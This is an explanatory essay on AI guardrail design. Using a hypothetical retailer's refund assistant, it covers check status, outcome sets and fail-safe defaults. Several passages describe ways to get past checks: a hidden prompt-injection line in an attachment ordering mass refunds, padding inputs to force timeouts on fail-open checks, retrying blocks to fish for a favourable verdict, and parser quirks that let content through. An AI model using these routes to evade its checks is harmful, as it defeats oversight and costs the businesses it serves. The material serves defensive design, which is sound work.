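# Guardrail decision outcomes and fail-safe defaults in AI content checking

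## What a guardrail does and the words used to describe it

A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and determines what should happen to them. It sits outside the model and does not change it. Companies put guardrails around chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents to catch leaked personal data, harmful replies and attempts at misuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. It sorts these guardrails by position (before the model receives the input, while it runs, or after it produces an output) and by what does the checking (a fixed rule, a trained classifier, or another language model).

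Under one formal definition, a guardrail assesses a piece of content and returns one of two values, allow or block. After a block, the user sees a stock refusal instead of the model's reply. Two values are enough for analysing attacks but too few for running a service, because checkers also crash and time out. The system must then record the failure as an allow or a block, so an outage looks in the logs like a run of clean messages or a wave of violations. Distinguishing a failed check from one that found a problem requires a slightly larger set of outcomes.

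### One message through a retailer's assistant

A hypothetical retailer's assistant answers 1,000,000 customer messages and proposes 20,000 refunds a day. Its guardrail has three *checkers*, components that each examine content or a proposed action against a policy. A personal-data detector matches patterns such as card numbers and postal addresses. A harm classifier, a small trained model, scores each text from 0 to 1 for threats, abuse and dangerous advice. A prompt-injection detector, itself a language model, looks for text that tries to give the assistant's model new instructions.

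A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, pastes in a card number, and attaches the courier's damage report. At the input check, all three checkers examine the text and the attachment. The personal-data detector matches the card number, and the system replaces it with a placeholder. The harm classifier and the injection detector find nothing. The model then receives the cleaned message, looks up the order, drafts an apology and proposes a $40 refund. At the output check, the personal-data detector and the harm classifier examine the draft, since the model may have pulled another customer's address from the order database. The refund is a tool call, which is a model's request that other software do something, so it goes through a separate tool-call check. There the injection detector examines the proposed refund and everything the model took in before proposing it. In the last step,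 enforcement, the chat software sends the reply and the payment software pays the $40, each only if the guardrail's decision permits it.

The refund needs its own check because an attacker could hide a line in the damage report instructing the assistant to refund every order on the account. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) points out that an attacker can reach tool outputs, retrieved documents and the user's own message. The attacker can therefore write part of what the check examines.

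One checker could not easily do all three jobs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of acceptable items. It flagged only 54% of injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, with about the same rate of wrong blocks. A list of harm categories only partly covers violations of an agent's policy. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) notes a different gap in pattern matching, which cannot distinguish a live access key from one copied out of the documentation.

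### Findings, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A *finding* is the result of a completed check, such as a category, a score or a matched span of text. For the kettle message, the personal-data detector's finding is the card number and its position. The harm classifier's finding is a score, say 0.02. Before the system can use scores to identify violations, somebody must choose a *threshold*, the value at which it starts treating a message as a violation. With a threshold of 0.7, a message that scores 0.65 passes and one that scores 0.75 does not.

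Whether a high score means safe or unsafe is only a convention. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives an example that also uses a threshold of 0.7, but the score measures safety and the check blocks anything below the threshold. A text scoring 0.75 would pass in NVIDIA's example but count as a violation at the retailer. The toolkit no longer automatically converts numbers and true/false values into decisions, partly because "true" meant "safe" in some checks and "unsafe" in others. The person who writes the check must now state the decision.

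A *false positive* is a flag on content that the policy permits. The harm classifier makes one if it scores a customer's complaint that the kettle "nearly killed me" at 0.8. A *false negative* is a failure to flag content that the policy prohibits. The injection detector makes one if it finds nothing in a damage report that contains the hidden refund order. The false positive rate is the share of permitted content that is flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of prohibited content that is missed. Park and colleagues tested a language-model checker that looks for credentials and confidential material in prompts to coding tools. Of their 927 test prompts, 368 should have been stopped and the checker missed 13, a false negative rate of 3.5%. It wrongly blocked 17 of the other 559, a false positive rate of 3.0%.

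Those are good figures on prompts that the same team built from templates. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guardrail models, found that PolyGuard-8B, one of the better models, had 9.58% false negatives and 9.11% false positives on prompts. On the final responses of reasoning models, its F1 score (a measure out of 100% that both false negatives and false positives lower) was 29.89%. So the retailer cannot assume that a harm classifier that does well at the input check will also do well at the output check, and has to measure the two separately.

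Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the retailer lowers its harm threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, it catches more harmful messages but also stops more good ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI and AI safety, advises builders to plan for both kinds of error and adjust the threshold to seek a balance. The right balance depends on how serious the consequences of each error are.

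### What the mistakes cost the retailer

The costs below are as invented as the retailer.

| Event | Invented cost |
|---|---|
| A harmful message delivered | $50 |
| A good message stopped | $0.20 |
| A wrong refund paid | $100 |
| A good refund stopped | $5 |
| One human review | $2 |

Delivering one harmful message costs as much as stopping 250 good ones. For refunds, the ratio is only 20 to 1. Human review costs $2, as much as wrongly stopping ten ordinary messages, so it is expensive for a message but cheap compared with a refund.

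If nearly all of the million daily messages are harmless, a guardrail with a 3% false positive rate wrongly stops about 30,000 of them a day. Those errors cost $6,000, as much as delivering 120 harmful messages.

The retailer loses the $50 only when a harmful response is delivered, so a false negative by the checker does not cost the retailer anything if the model itself declines the request. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the guardrail lets it through *and* the model still produces something harmful. They report both the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and the share that end in a harmful response.

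### Status, outcome and enforcement

*Check status* records whether a checker finished checking the whole input. Its values are completed, partial, failed and skipped. If the harm classifier processed only one page of a ten-page damage report, the status is partial, and the classifier's score of 0.02 applies only to that page.

*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check the work of AI agents, similarly classifies each call as a valid pass, a valid fail, or no valid decision. A program that catches its own internal error and returns "fail" counts as having given a valid decision, even though it may not have finished the check. A verdict alone therefore cannot show whether the check was completed, so status needs its own field.

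A *timeout* is the limit on how long the system waits for a checker before recording the check as failed. Park and colleagues set theirs at 10 seconds. Half of their checks finished within 669 milliseconds and 95% within 2,397 milliseconds, so a two-second limit would have failed at least one check in twenty. On the retailer's traffic, that would be 50,000 or more messages a day, even if the messages were acceptable and the checker was working. A longer limit can keep customers waiting longer. Wang and colleagues measure this extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it.

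An *outcome* is the system's decision on an item, taken from a fixed list. The retailer's list has allow, redact, clarify, block, abstain and escalate. In the kettle example, the outcome was redact at the input check and allow for both the reply and the refund. *Enforcement* is the separate step that carries out the decision. In NVIDIA's toolkit, a block outcome contains no refusal text, and the software that runs the conversation picks the wording.

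A guardrail can return an outcome that is not enforced. NVIDIA's toolkit has a "transform" outcome, which replaces the checked content with a rewritten version, but according to its documentation, the rewrite does not apply to streaming output, which reaches the user piece by piece as the model produces it. If the retailer streamed its replies and logged only outcomes, the log could show an address as removed when the customer had already seen it.

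### Where "fail-safe defaults" comes from

The terms used for safe failure are much older than AI guardrails. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. The one they called fail-safe defaults reads: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a system refuses to open a file unless a rule grants access.

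They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out somebody who should have access, so people soon notice it, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let in somebody who should not have access, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

The principle of fail-safe defaults concerns what a system does when permission is missing. *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, traces the whole tradition to this principle and describes it as a rule for access control. Later writers applied it to other settings and added principles that the original 1975 paper had not considered, including some about fallbacks. The phrase has also become separated from its source, as only two of the 148 papers list the original in their references.

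At the retailer, the principle is enough to decide what happens when a customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order. Every component works and no rule grants the refund, so the assistant refuses. The principle does not determine what to do when the injection detector times out on the kettle request. That customer may well be entitled to the $40, but the check has not shown whether the request is clean.

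Current writing on guardrails mostly concerns broken components, as in the kettle example. Park and colleagues call their design fail-closed because it blocks when the checker times out, hits a network error or returns an unreadable reply. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system that "fails closed" when no model is loaded, when the model cannot classify the case, or when it runs out of time. The system then tells staff to triage by hand and adds nothing to the patient queue. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on robots controlled by language models, uses one label for both missing permission and component failure. Its gate rejects an action when the robot's mission authorisation has expired, which is missing permission in the 1975 sense, and also when the policy checker throws an error.

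Stretching the principle this far is defensible. Evron (2026) does so openly in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* for tools that scan code for security holes, where coverage needs protecting and a failure must therefore not count as a pass. The point that wrongful refusals get noticed also applies to the retailer, since customers complain about refunds they did not get and seldom about refunds they should not have got. The assumption that refusing is safe applies less well, because refusal costs the retailer money every time the customer was in the right. The choice of fallback therefore needs a separate argument.

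### Fail-open and fail-closed

A *fallback* is the action that a system's owner sets in advance for when a check fails. The two extremes are *fail-open*, where the system lets the item through unchecked, and *fail-closed*, where it stops the item. For example, if the injection detector is down, a fail-open assistant still pays for the kettle, while a fail-closed one does not.

Readers should be careful here, because some papers use the same words for wrong verdicts by a checker that is working normally. Azizi and colleagues define two error rates:

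- fail-open rate = prohibited items allowed ÷ all prohibited items
- fail-closed rate = permitted items blocked ÷ all permitted items

These are the false negative rate and the false positive rate under other names. It makes sense to report them separately because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. On prompt-injection screening, one small language model in the comparison had a fail-open rate of 0.7%, the lowest of any tested, because it blocked nearly every message, including all the permitted ones.

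The same system can be fail-closed in one sense and fail-open in the other. Park and colleagues' checker is fail-closed because it blocks on any error, but it also let through 13 of 368 prompts that it should have stopped, which is a fail-open rate of 3.5% by Azizi and colleagues' definition. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label "fails closed" how often a product misses prompts it should block. The two kinds of failure also need different repairs. Wrong verdicts call for a better model, policy or threshold, while outages call for a more reliable service or a different fallback.

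Two papers use these terms in other senses. *Text2NGAC* (2026), on extracting access rules from written policies, uses them for faults in the rules themselves: a rule that grants too much fails open, and one that drops a legitimate grant fails closed. *BACGUARD* (2026) is a web application guard that, in its rule-only mode, is "fail-open" towards any address in the application that its rules do not resolve, so as not to disrupt harmless pages nobody has listed yet. Nothing has broken in that case. No rule covers the request, which is the situation Saltzer and Schroeder considered, but BACGUARD's default is the opposite of theirs.

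A team discussing all of these problems together will do better if it uses "fail-open" and "fail-closed" only for checks that returned nothing usable, calls wrong verdicts false negatives or false positives, and describes cases the rules don't cover as gaps in the rules.

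## A failed check is not a decision

If the injection detector times out and the payment software withholds the $40 refund for the kettle, the customer goes without the money, just as if the detector had flagged the refund. But the detector made no decision about the refund, because it never finished checking it. Staff need to know which happened to decide whether to rerun the check, repair the detector or adjust its threshold.

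The retailer therefore records each check's status separately from the finding and the outcome. The table below shows how status and finding together lead to an outcome when the injection detector reads the courier's ten-page damage report.

| Status | The finding field contains "injection" | The finding field contains "no injection" |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The detector read all ten pages and found an order to refund everything on the account. Block the refund. | The detector read all ten pages and found no such order. Pay the $40. |
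| Partial | It read page one and found the order there. Block the refund. | It read page one and found nothing. Nine pages remain unchecked, so use the fallback. |
| Failed | It crashed, and the software wrote "injection" as a default. Discard the value and use the fallback. | It timed out, and the field still holds its starting value. Discard the value and use the fallback. |
| Skipped | It never ran, so the value must have come from somewhere else, such as an earlier request. Discard it and look for the bug. | An engineer had switched the detector off. Pay only if the policy lets refunds through without this check. |

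A partial check can show that a problem exists, but not that there is none. One hidden instruction on page one of a ten-page document is enough to stop the refund, whatever the other nine pages contain. A partial check is enough only when the outcome is to stop the item. If the personal-data detector reads only one page and finds a card number, removing that number does not make the nine unchecked pages fit to pass on.

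The "failed" row contains values because software often fills in a field before the check runs. At the retailer, a harm score of 0 means harmless, so if the classifier crashes before scoring, a leftover 0 can make the message look harmless. In NVIDIA's example, where a high score means safe, the same 0 would look like a violation. A simple precaution is to set the status to "failed" at the start and change it only when a complete, valid answer arrives, so that a crash at any point leaves the correct status in the log.

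### How checks fail

When a checker is *unreachable*, the system receives either no response or an error from a server in between. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a batch of 200 language model requests that all returned HTTP 502, the error a server sends when it gets no valid response from the service behind it. They archived the batch and counted none of it as the model's judgment.

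A *timed-out* checker may still be running. If the retailer stops waiting after two seconds and the injection detector returns a result after three, the result comes too late for the refund decision, but the retailer can log it and use it to judge whether two seconds is too short. Long inputs usually take longer to check, so an attacker may be able to cause a timeout by padding the damage report.

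*Malformed output* is an answer that the receiving program cannot parse. Language-model checkers are prone to this because they write their verdicts as text, and one missing bracket can make a whole answer unreadable. They can also reach their output limit before giving a verdict. This happened six times when Jing and colleagues put 1,215 permission questions to GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies written policies. The researchers counted those six cases as unavailable decisions rather than denials.

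An *unrecognised label* is readable but is not one of the values that the program expects. From PolicyGuard-4B, a guardrail model unrelated to Park and colleagues' PolicyGuard, Jing and colleagues accepted only the complete labels "violation" and "no_violation". On 67 of 160 inputs, the model produced neither. A program that blocks on "violation" and allows everything else would have let those 67 actions through. A program that allows on "no_violation" and blocks everything else would have stopped them. A programmer could write either one without ever thinking about failure. (If "unknown" is one of the answers that a checker is designed to give, it is an abstention and the check has not failed.)

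Sometimes the checker examines only part of the input. Many classifiers accept a limited length of text, and the software around them may cut longer texts to fit. The classifier then returns an ordinary score that doesn't show the cut, so the retailer has to compare how much it sent with how much the checker examined. Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses, makes this comparison possible for virus scans. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* reference page, a scan returns the size of the scanned content in bytes.

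The checker cannot examine an *unsupported file type*. For example, a customer might send the damage report as a voice message, which a text classifier cannot read. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filters on its Azure OpenAI service do not cover prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper. The status is skipped if the system recognises the file type and does not call the checker, and failed if it calls the checker and gets an error.

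Configuration can also cause a check to be skipped. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, lets a customer apply one guardrail to both models and agents. But Microsoft does not yet support some checks for agents, including groundedness, which tests whether a reply agrees with its source documents. If a customer attaches a guardrail with a groundedness control to an agent, that control will have no effect on the agent. Anyone who reads only the configuration will think the check is running.

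### How three interfaces report a failure

Model Armor runs several filters on a text, including ones for prompt injection, malicious links, personal data and harmful content. In its response, the field *filterMatchState* is MATCH_FOUND if at least one filter matched and NO_MATCH_FOUND if none did. A separate field, *invocationResult*, is SUCCESS if all the filters ran, PARTIAL if some did not, and FAILURE if none did.

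If every filter fails, no filter has matched, so a response can contain NO_MATCH_FOUND alongside FAILURE. Google Cloud says NO_MATCH_FOUND means the input passed all filters, which would be untrue here. A program that reads only *filterMatchState* would treat the text as clean.

Google's PARTIAL means that some of the *filters* did not run, whereas the partial status in the table above means that one checker read only some of the *input*. Model Armor's closest equivalent to that status is the *findingsTruncated* field in the personal-data filter's results. It indicates that the response may not list every finding, because the input was too large or the server reached a resource limit. A retailer that redacts card numbers needs to check this field even when *invocationResult* is SUCCESS, or it may remove the listed numbers and pass on the rest.

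Each filter in Model Armor also has its own execution state, but the only values in use are success and skipped. Google uses "skipped" for server errors and permission problems, so there is no separate label for a failed filter, though an accompanying message can give the reason. Customers can also configure the service to ignore partial failures. A retailer that does so should still log *invocationResult*, or it will have no record of which messages missed a filter.

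Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, makes filter failures less visible. If the filter finds prohibited content in a prompt, the caller receives HTTP 400, the code for a rejected request. If the filter removes part of the model's reply, the caller receives HTTP 200, the code for success, with the *finish_reason* field set to "content_filter". If the filter is down or too slow, the caller also receives HTTP 200, but with the model's unfiltered text. In Microsoft's example of this case, *finish_reason* is "length", the normal value for a reply that reached its maximum length. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the filter results, with the code "content_filter_error" and a message that the contents are not filtered.

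Azure's prompt filter returns an HTTP error when it has worked and found something, while HTTP 200 may mean that the filter did not work at all. A programmer could easily misread both by treating the error as a failed call and HTTP 200 as a pass. Microsoft still documented this behaviour in April 2026 and advises developers to check for the error object.

The location of the error object differs between versions of Microsoft's documentation. A November 2025 version puts it in *content_filter_result*, while the April 2026 version puts it in *content_filter_results*, with an "s". A program that looks under the wrong name misses the error and continues.

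Looking for evidence that the check succeeded is more reliable than looking for an error. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, optional annotations return a severity level for each of four harm categories, with "safe" as the lowest. The retailer could require all four levels before it treats a reply as checked. Missing annotations would then count as a failed check, whatever Microsoft calls the error field.

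Access control has had a standard vocabulary for this problem for years. XACML is a language for writing access rules and for exchanging requests and answers about them, published by the standards body OASIS. It separates the program that evaluates the rules, the *policy decision point*, from the program that carries out the answer, the *policy enforcement point*. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines four possible decisions, which would apply to the retailer's refunds as follows:

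- **Permit**: the rules allow the request. The customer bought the kettle last week and the retailer accepts returns for 30 days.
- **Deny**: the rules forbid the request. The order belongs to somebody else.
- **NotApplicable**: no policy covers the request. The customer wants a refund on a gift card, and nobody has written a rule about gift cards.
- **Indeterminate**: the decision point cannot evaluate the request. It needs the purchase date and the order database is down.

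A separate status element can give the reason for an Indeterminate answer. The code "missing-attribute" means that the decision point lacks information, such as the purchase date, and the answer may list the missing items. The enforcement point can then add the date and resubmit the request. OASIS forbids the decision point from listing an item that the enforcement point has already supplied, so this exchange has to end. The codes "syntax-error" and "processing-error" cover faults in the policy, the request or the decision point, which supplying the purchase date would not fix.

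XACML leaves the handling of Indeterminate to the enforcement point. A "deny-biased" enforcement point refuses everything except Permit, and a "permit-biased" one allows everything except Deny. For a third type, "base", OASIS leaves the behaviour undefined for both NotApplicable and Indeterminate. The same Indeterminate result can therefore stop a refund at one company and release it at another, even when both decision points have accurately reported that they could not reach a decision.

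NotApplicable needs to be a separate value because a gap in the rules can be an accident. OASIS warns about web servers that treat NotApplicable as permission. One web address can have several spellings, and if a rule prohibits only one of them, a request with another spelling matches no rule and those servers let it through. OASIS recommends writing a rule that denies whatever the other rules do not cover. It has kept the same four values in its committee draft of version 4.0.

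| Interface | Where the verdict is | Where a failure appears | What a program sees if it reads only the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | *filterMatchState* | *invocationResult*, plus an execution state for each filter | A failed run can look clean |
| Azure OpenAI | HTTP code and *finish_reason* | An error object in the filter results | Unfiltered text looks like filtered text |
| XACML 3.0 | Decision | The same field, as Indeterminate, with details in the status | The failure is visible |

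XACML's arrangement is the hardest to misread, because the field that holds the decision also shows when no decision was reached. In content checking, however, one field cannot hold both "partial" and "found an injection on page one". A guardrail that uses two fields can record both, but every program that reads the finding must also read the status.

### The AuthorizationPairs experiment

Jing and colleagues measured how often failed checks are mistaken for refusals. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, tests whether a reviewer allows an action when the person has permission for it and stops the same action when the person does not. Each of its 50 scenarios combines one policy and one complete operation, such as a refund of a set amount, with four different sets of evidence about who authorised the operation. The operation is permitted under two of the sets and forbidden under the other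 two. For example, a refund might be permitted while an employee's delegated authority is active but forbidden after a manager revokes it. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks is therefore right half the time.

Three annotators with experience in security labelled all 200 cases independently. All three agreed on 186 cases and settled the other 14 by discussion. Ten scenarios served only to check that the software worked, which left 40 scenarios, or 160 test inputs, half of them lawful and half forbidden.

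If the reviewer answered "allow", the software carried out the operation in a simulated environment, and separate programs checked the resulting balances, database rows or files. The set-up failed closed, meaning that the software did not carry out the operation if it received any other answer, including one it could not read.

The team then compared four ways of asking the same model for a decision:

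- *Direct review* asks for the decision alone.
- *Structured review* also asks for the policy requirements, a finding on each and the supporting evidence, all in JSON, a text format for structured data.
- *NeMo self-check* uses the yes-or-no check from NVIDIA's toolkit.
- *Schema review* uses the same prompt as structured review, but the software restricts the model as it writes, so that it can only produce text in the required JSON format.

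This restriction, called schema decoding, controls the names and types of the fields and contains no information about who has permission for what. Structured and schema review differ only in this restriction, so any difference in their results comes from it.

The team ran all four on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B (about 9 and 27 billion parameters). They switched off the models' extended reasoning and ran each combination three times with different random seeds. The table lists the results of the three runs in order.

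| Model and interface | Forbidden actions carried out (of 80) | Lawful actions carried out (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, direct | 3, 0, 14 | 57, 41, 71 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 9B, structured | 1, 1, 2 | 13, 10, 10 | 117, 121, 124 |
| 9B, NeMo self-check | 74, 60, 80 | 80, 80, 80 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 9B, schema | 6, 0, 3 | 69, 68, 68 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 27B, direct | 1, 0, 2 | 74, 73, 74 | 0, 0, 0 |
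| 27B, structured | 1, 1, 0 | 48, 45, 51 | 48, 50, 48 |
| 27B, NeMo self-check | 6, 3, 11 | 76, 75, 78 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 27B, schema | 0, 0, 0 | 75, 75, 74 | 0, 0, 0 |

With structured review, the smaller model gave no usable decision on about three quarters of the inputs, and the larger model gave none on about 30%. All of these answers ended normally and below the output limit, so they were not cut off. With schema decoding, both models gave a usable decision every time and wrote about as much text as with structured review.

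An earlier run on the smaller model makes it possible to work out what happened to every request. The team had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero. Neither structured nor schema review let any forbidden actions through, so the two would have looked equally good in a report that counted only forbidden actions.

| What happened at temperature zero | Structured review | Schema review |
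|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action carried out | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden action denied | 22 | 80 |
| Forbidden action stopped by an unusable answer | 58 | 0 |
| Lawful action carried out | 10 | 71 |
| Lawful action stopped by a usable answer | 3 | 9 |
| Lawful action stopped by an unusable answer | 67 | 0 |

Structured review stopped 150 of the 160 requests, but 125 of those stops happened because the review itself failed. Of these failures, 124 came from a trivial mistake, a JSON syntax error inside a list of evidence, and the other came from a list that was too long. Of the 35 usable answers, 32 were correct, although those requests may have been easier than the rest.

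Fixing the output format raised the number of completed lawful requests from 10 to 71 out of 80. Someone who saw only that 70 requests had not gone through before the fix might have concluded that the model was too strict, and rewritten the policy or chosen a more lenient model.

The repair did not make the decisions reliable. In the repeated runs, schema review on the smaller model still let through up to six forbidden actions, and on the larger model it stopped five or six lawful ones each time. Compared with direct review at temperature zero, schema review allowed 13 more lawful requests but refused two that direct review had allowed. One of those was a $75 refund by an employee with authority to refund up to $100.

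It is also unclear whether schema review is worth using instead of direct review, which produced no unusable answers in any run. Only one of the six comparisons between them in the repeated runs showed a statistically significant difference in lawful requests completed, after correcting for multiple comparisons. Schema review produced roughly fifty times as much text. A retailer that does not need written reasons for each refund decision could avoid most format failures by asking the model a simpler question.

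These failure rates may not apply elsewhere, because they come from two models in one family, with one detailed prompt and a strict parser. When Jing and colleagues tested eight ready-made configurations on the same 160 inputs, six always gave a usable decision. PolicyGuard-4B gave 67 unusable answers, and NVIDIA's Nemotron gave 12. So the retailer should not expect three quarters of its checks to fail, but it has to measure the rate for every combination of model, prompt and parser it uses.

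A check can also complete and still be worthless. In one run, the NeMo self-check on the smaller model gave a usable answer to all 160 inputs, but it always answered "allow" and so stopped none of the 80 forbidden actions. Status therefore has to be recorded alongside accuracy, not instead of it.

### The argument for recording status separately

The case for a separate status can be set out in steps:

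1. Some checks end without a usable finding.
2. The system must still let the item through or stop it.
3. If the log contains only "allow" and "block", a failed check therefore gets the same label as a completed one.
4. Failed checks and completed checks call for different responses.
5. Nobody can recover the difference from the labels afterwards.
6. Therefore the system should record the status of each check separately from the outcome.

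The evidence above is enough to establish premise 1. Holding the refund until a person looks at it would still stop it in the meantime, so that option doesn't undermine premise 2. Premise 3 then follows.

Premise 4 is true of repairs, as the JSON errors showed, and also of retries. If the injection detector crashes, it is reasonable to run it again because it has not given a verdict. Running it again after a denial is risky, because a language model may answer differently the second time. In the three runs of direct review on the smaller model, 3, 0 and 14 forbidden actions got through on the same requests. If the retailer retried every block, an attacker would get several chances at a favourable answer. The retailer needs to know which blocks were failures so that it can retry only those.

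Premise 5 is the weakest because most services keep error logs, which an engineer could match against the blocked refunds. Jing and colleagues accept that complete logs from another evaluation system could support the same analysis. The argument therefore shows only that the status must be available for each item, and a separate field is the easiest way to do that. Error logs are a poor substitute if they lack the item's identifier or if the company deletes them after a week.

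The retailer also needs status because it cannot measure how many lawful requests get through. Jing and colleagues had three experts label which requests were lawful, so they could see that structured review let through only 10 out of 80 lawful ones. The retailer has no such labels for its 20,000 daily refunds, but it can still count failed checks without knowing the right answers.

Suppose the injection detector flags 100 refunds a day and fails on another 400, and the retailer logs all 500 as blocks. The block rate is 2.5%, five times the detector's actual flag rate. A manager who thinks this is too high might raise the detector's threshold until it flags only 50. The log would still show 450 blocks, and the detector would miss more attacks. If nearly all of the 400 failures were good refunds, they would cost the retailer about $2,000 a day at $5 each, and changing the threshold would not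 reduce that loss.

### Does the caller need more than "go" or "stop"?

An engineer might object that these distinctions don't matter to the software that called the guardrail, because it can only pay the $40 or not pay it. If it receives four statuses and several findings, it has more cases that it could mishandle, as with the program that allowed everything except "violation". XACML's deny-biased enforcement point appears to support this objection, since it reduces four decisions to two.

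The objection is right for the payment software, which should receive a plain instruction to pay or not to pay. One component should work out that instruction from the status, the finding and the retailer's policy. If every program that calls the guardrail had to interpret "partial" for itself, some would get it wrong.

But other parts of the system use the result too. The software that schedules retries needs a record that the check failed. The engineers on call need it too, because they should get an alert when 400 checks fail but not when the detector catches 400 attacks. The chat software needs it to avoid telling an honest customer that the retailer has refused a refund when nobody has judged the request. Reducing the result to "go" or "stop" is harmless as the last step before payment. XACML also does this at the last step, after its decision point has returned one of four answers.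 If the checker itself reduces the result, the information is lost before these other users can get it.

The customer does not need the details of the failure. An attacker who learned that a 200-page attachment makes the detector time out could use that to get past any check that fails open. OASIS lets a decision point withhold the details of an internal error for security reasons. The retailer can likewise tell the customer that it is still processing the refund and keep the reason in its own log.

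## Choosing a fixed set of outcomes

The component that decides whether the retailer pays a refund must choose from a fixed list of outcomes. *Allow* passes the item on unchanged, and *redact* passes it on with part of it removed or replaced. *Clarify* holds it while the customer answers a question, *escalate* holds it for a human reviewer, and *block* stops it. The sixth outcome, *abstain*, means that a checker ran properly but could not judge the item. The guardrail cannot return *abstain* as its final decision on a refund, because the payment software would have no instruction to follow. A rule has to convert it into one of the other five.

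The list is closed, so the software accepts no other values. Each refund check ends with exactly one outcome, however many checkers examine the refund, and each outcome triggers a different enforcement step. Having one outcome per refund also makes the log easy to verify. If the assistant proposes 20,000 refunds in a day, the log must contain 20,000 first outcomes. If it contains only 19,940, then 60 refunds are missing an outcome.

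If one checker returns "looks risky", another 0.82 and a third "probably fine", nobody can count how many refunds the guardrail stopped without first making up a rule for interpreting those answers. Even the 0.82 is ambiguous, because a high score means a violation in some checks and safety in others.

Scores and explanations are still worth keeping alongside the outcome. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a guide to its open-source guardrail, shows scans that return a decision, a reason and a score. A question about the weather in New York gets "allow" with a score of 0.0, and an attempted prompt injection gets "block" with 0.95. Meta describes the score as the trustworthiness of the decision, but by that definition the 0.0 would mean that the decision to allow the weather question is untrustworthy. A program can avoid this problem by acting on the decision field instead of the score.

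### Allow and block

*Allow* means the item moves to the next step unchanged. It does not mean the item is harmless, because the guardrail may have allowed it as a fallback after a failed check, and a later check may still stop it.

*Block* stops the item permanently. A customer who still wants the refund has to make a new request, which gets its own check. Clarify and escalate also hold the payment, but an answer or an approval can release it.

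Neither definition specifies the message the customer reads. The chat software writes the refusal, as in NVIDIA's toolkit, so the retailer can rephrase it or add a Spanish version without changing any decisions. If the decision were the sentence "Sorry, I can't help with that", a program counting blocks would have to search for that sentence. It would miss every block after the wording changed and would also count replies in which the model itself had declined.

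The effect of a block depends on where it happens. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* documents the checks in the add-on "harness" for Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit for building agents. If a check blocks a prompt, the software skips the model and sends the user a refusal. If it blocks the model's final output, the software raises an error instead of returning the output, and the calling program has to decide what to do next. If it blocks a tool call, the tool does not run and the model receives the refusal text in place of a result, so it can explain the problem or try another approach.

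### What "true" meant in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails used to convert true-or-false answers into decisions with a setting called *output_mapping*. Two examples in NVIDIA's migration guide show the difficulty. The function *check_output_safety* returns true if a reply is safe, while a check built on *detect_hallucination* returns true if the model has made something up. Any single rule for interpreting "true" would misread one of them. With the wrong mapping, the guardrail would block sound replies and deliver invented ones.

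A check that makes a guardrail decision now returns a *RailOutcome*, which is allow, block or transform. Code that still uses the old setting stops with an error, so an engineer finds the problem when upgrading. The toolkit also rejects an allow or block that contains rewritten text, and a transform that contains none. A check can attach its score as metadata, but NVIDIA tells developers not to let other programs base the decision on it.

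Developers can still mishandle the explicit outcomes. The property *is_blocked* is true only for a block, so if a developer's own conversation script tests only that property, it will treat a transform as an allow and continue with the original text, including the card number.

Other toolkits still differ in what "true" means. In Pydantic's harness it means that the content is allowed, while in the sample code in Meta's *Adding a Custom Scanner* it means that the scanner has found a forbidden keyword. Meta's function, reused unchanged as a Pydantic check, would let through texts that contain the keyword and block all others. Pydantic's harness also accepts values other than true and false. Because Python treats any non-empty text as true, a classifier that returns "unsafe" lets the content through. The harness currently gives a warning when this happens, and Pydantic plans to make it an error.

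### Six published sets compared

Three recent designs for AI agents have their own closed lists of outcomes. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that authorises an agent's actions before they run. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) covers systems in which several agents exchange messages. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a specification that different vendors could implement. The table matches the outcomes from these designs and the three toolkits above to the retailer's list.

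| System | Allow | Redact | Clarify | Block | Abstain | Escalate | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | allow | transform | – | block | – | – | – |
| Faramesh | permit | – | – | deny | – | defer | – |
| MAS-Guard | allow | – | confirmation (in part) | block | – | – | reflection |
| AARM | allow | modify | – | deny | defer | step-up authorization | – |
| Pydantic AI harness | allow | replace | – | block | – | approve | retry |
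| LlamaFirewall (values in Meta's examples) | allow | – | – | block | – | – | – |

Some of these matches are loose. Transform, modify and replace cover any rewriting, not just the removal of personal data. "Defer" has two meanings. In Faramesh, it suspends an action until a person approves it, the policy changes or outside confirmation arrives. In AARM, it applies to actions whose risk the system cannot yet determine, and a separate outcome covers requests for further authorisation.

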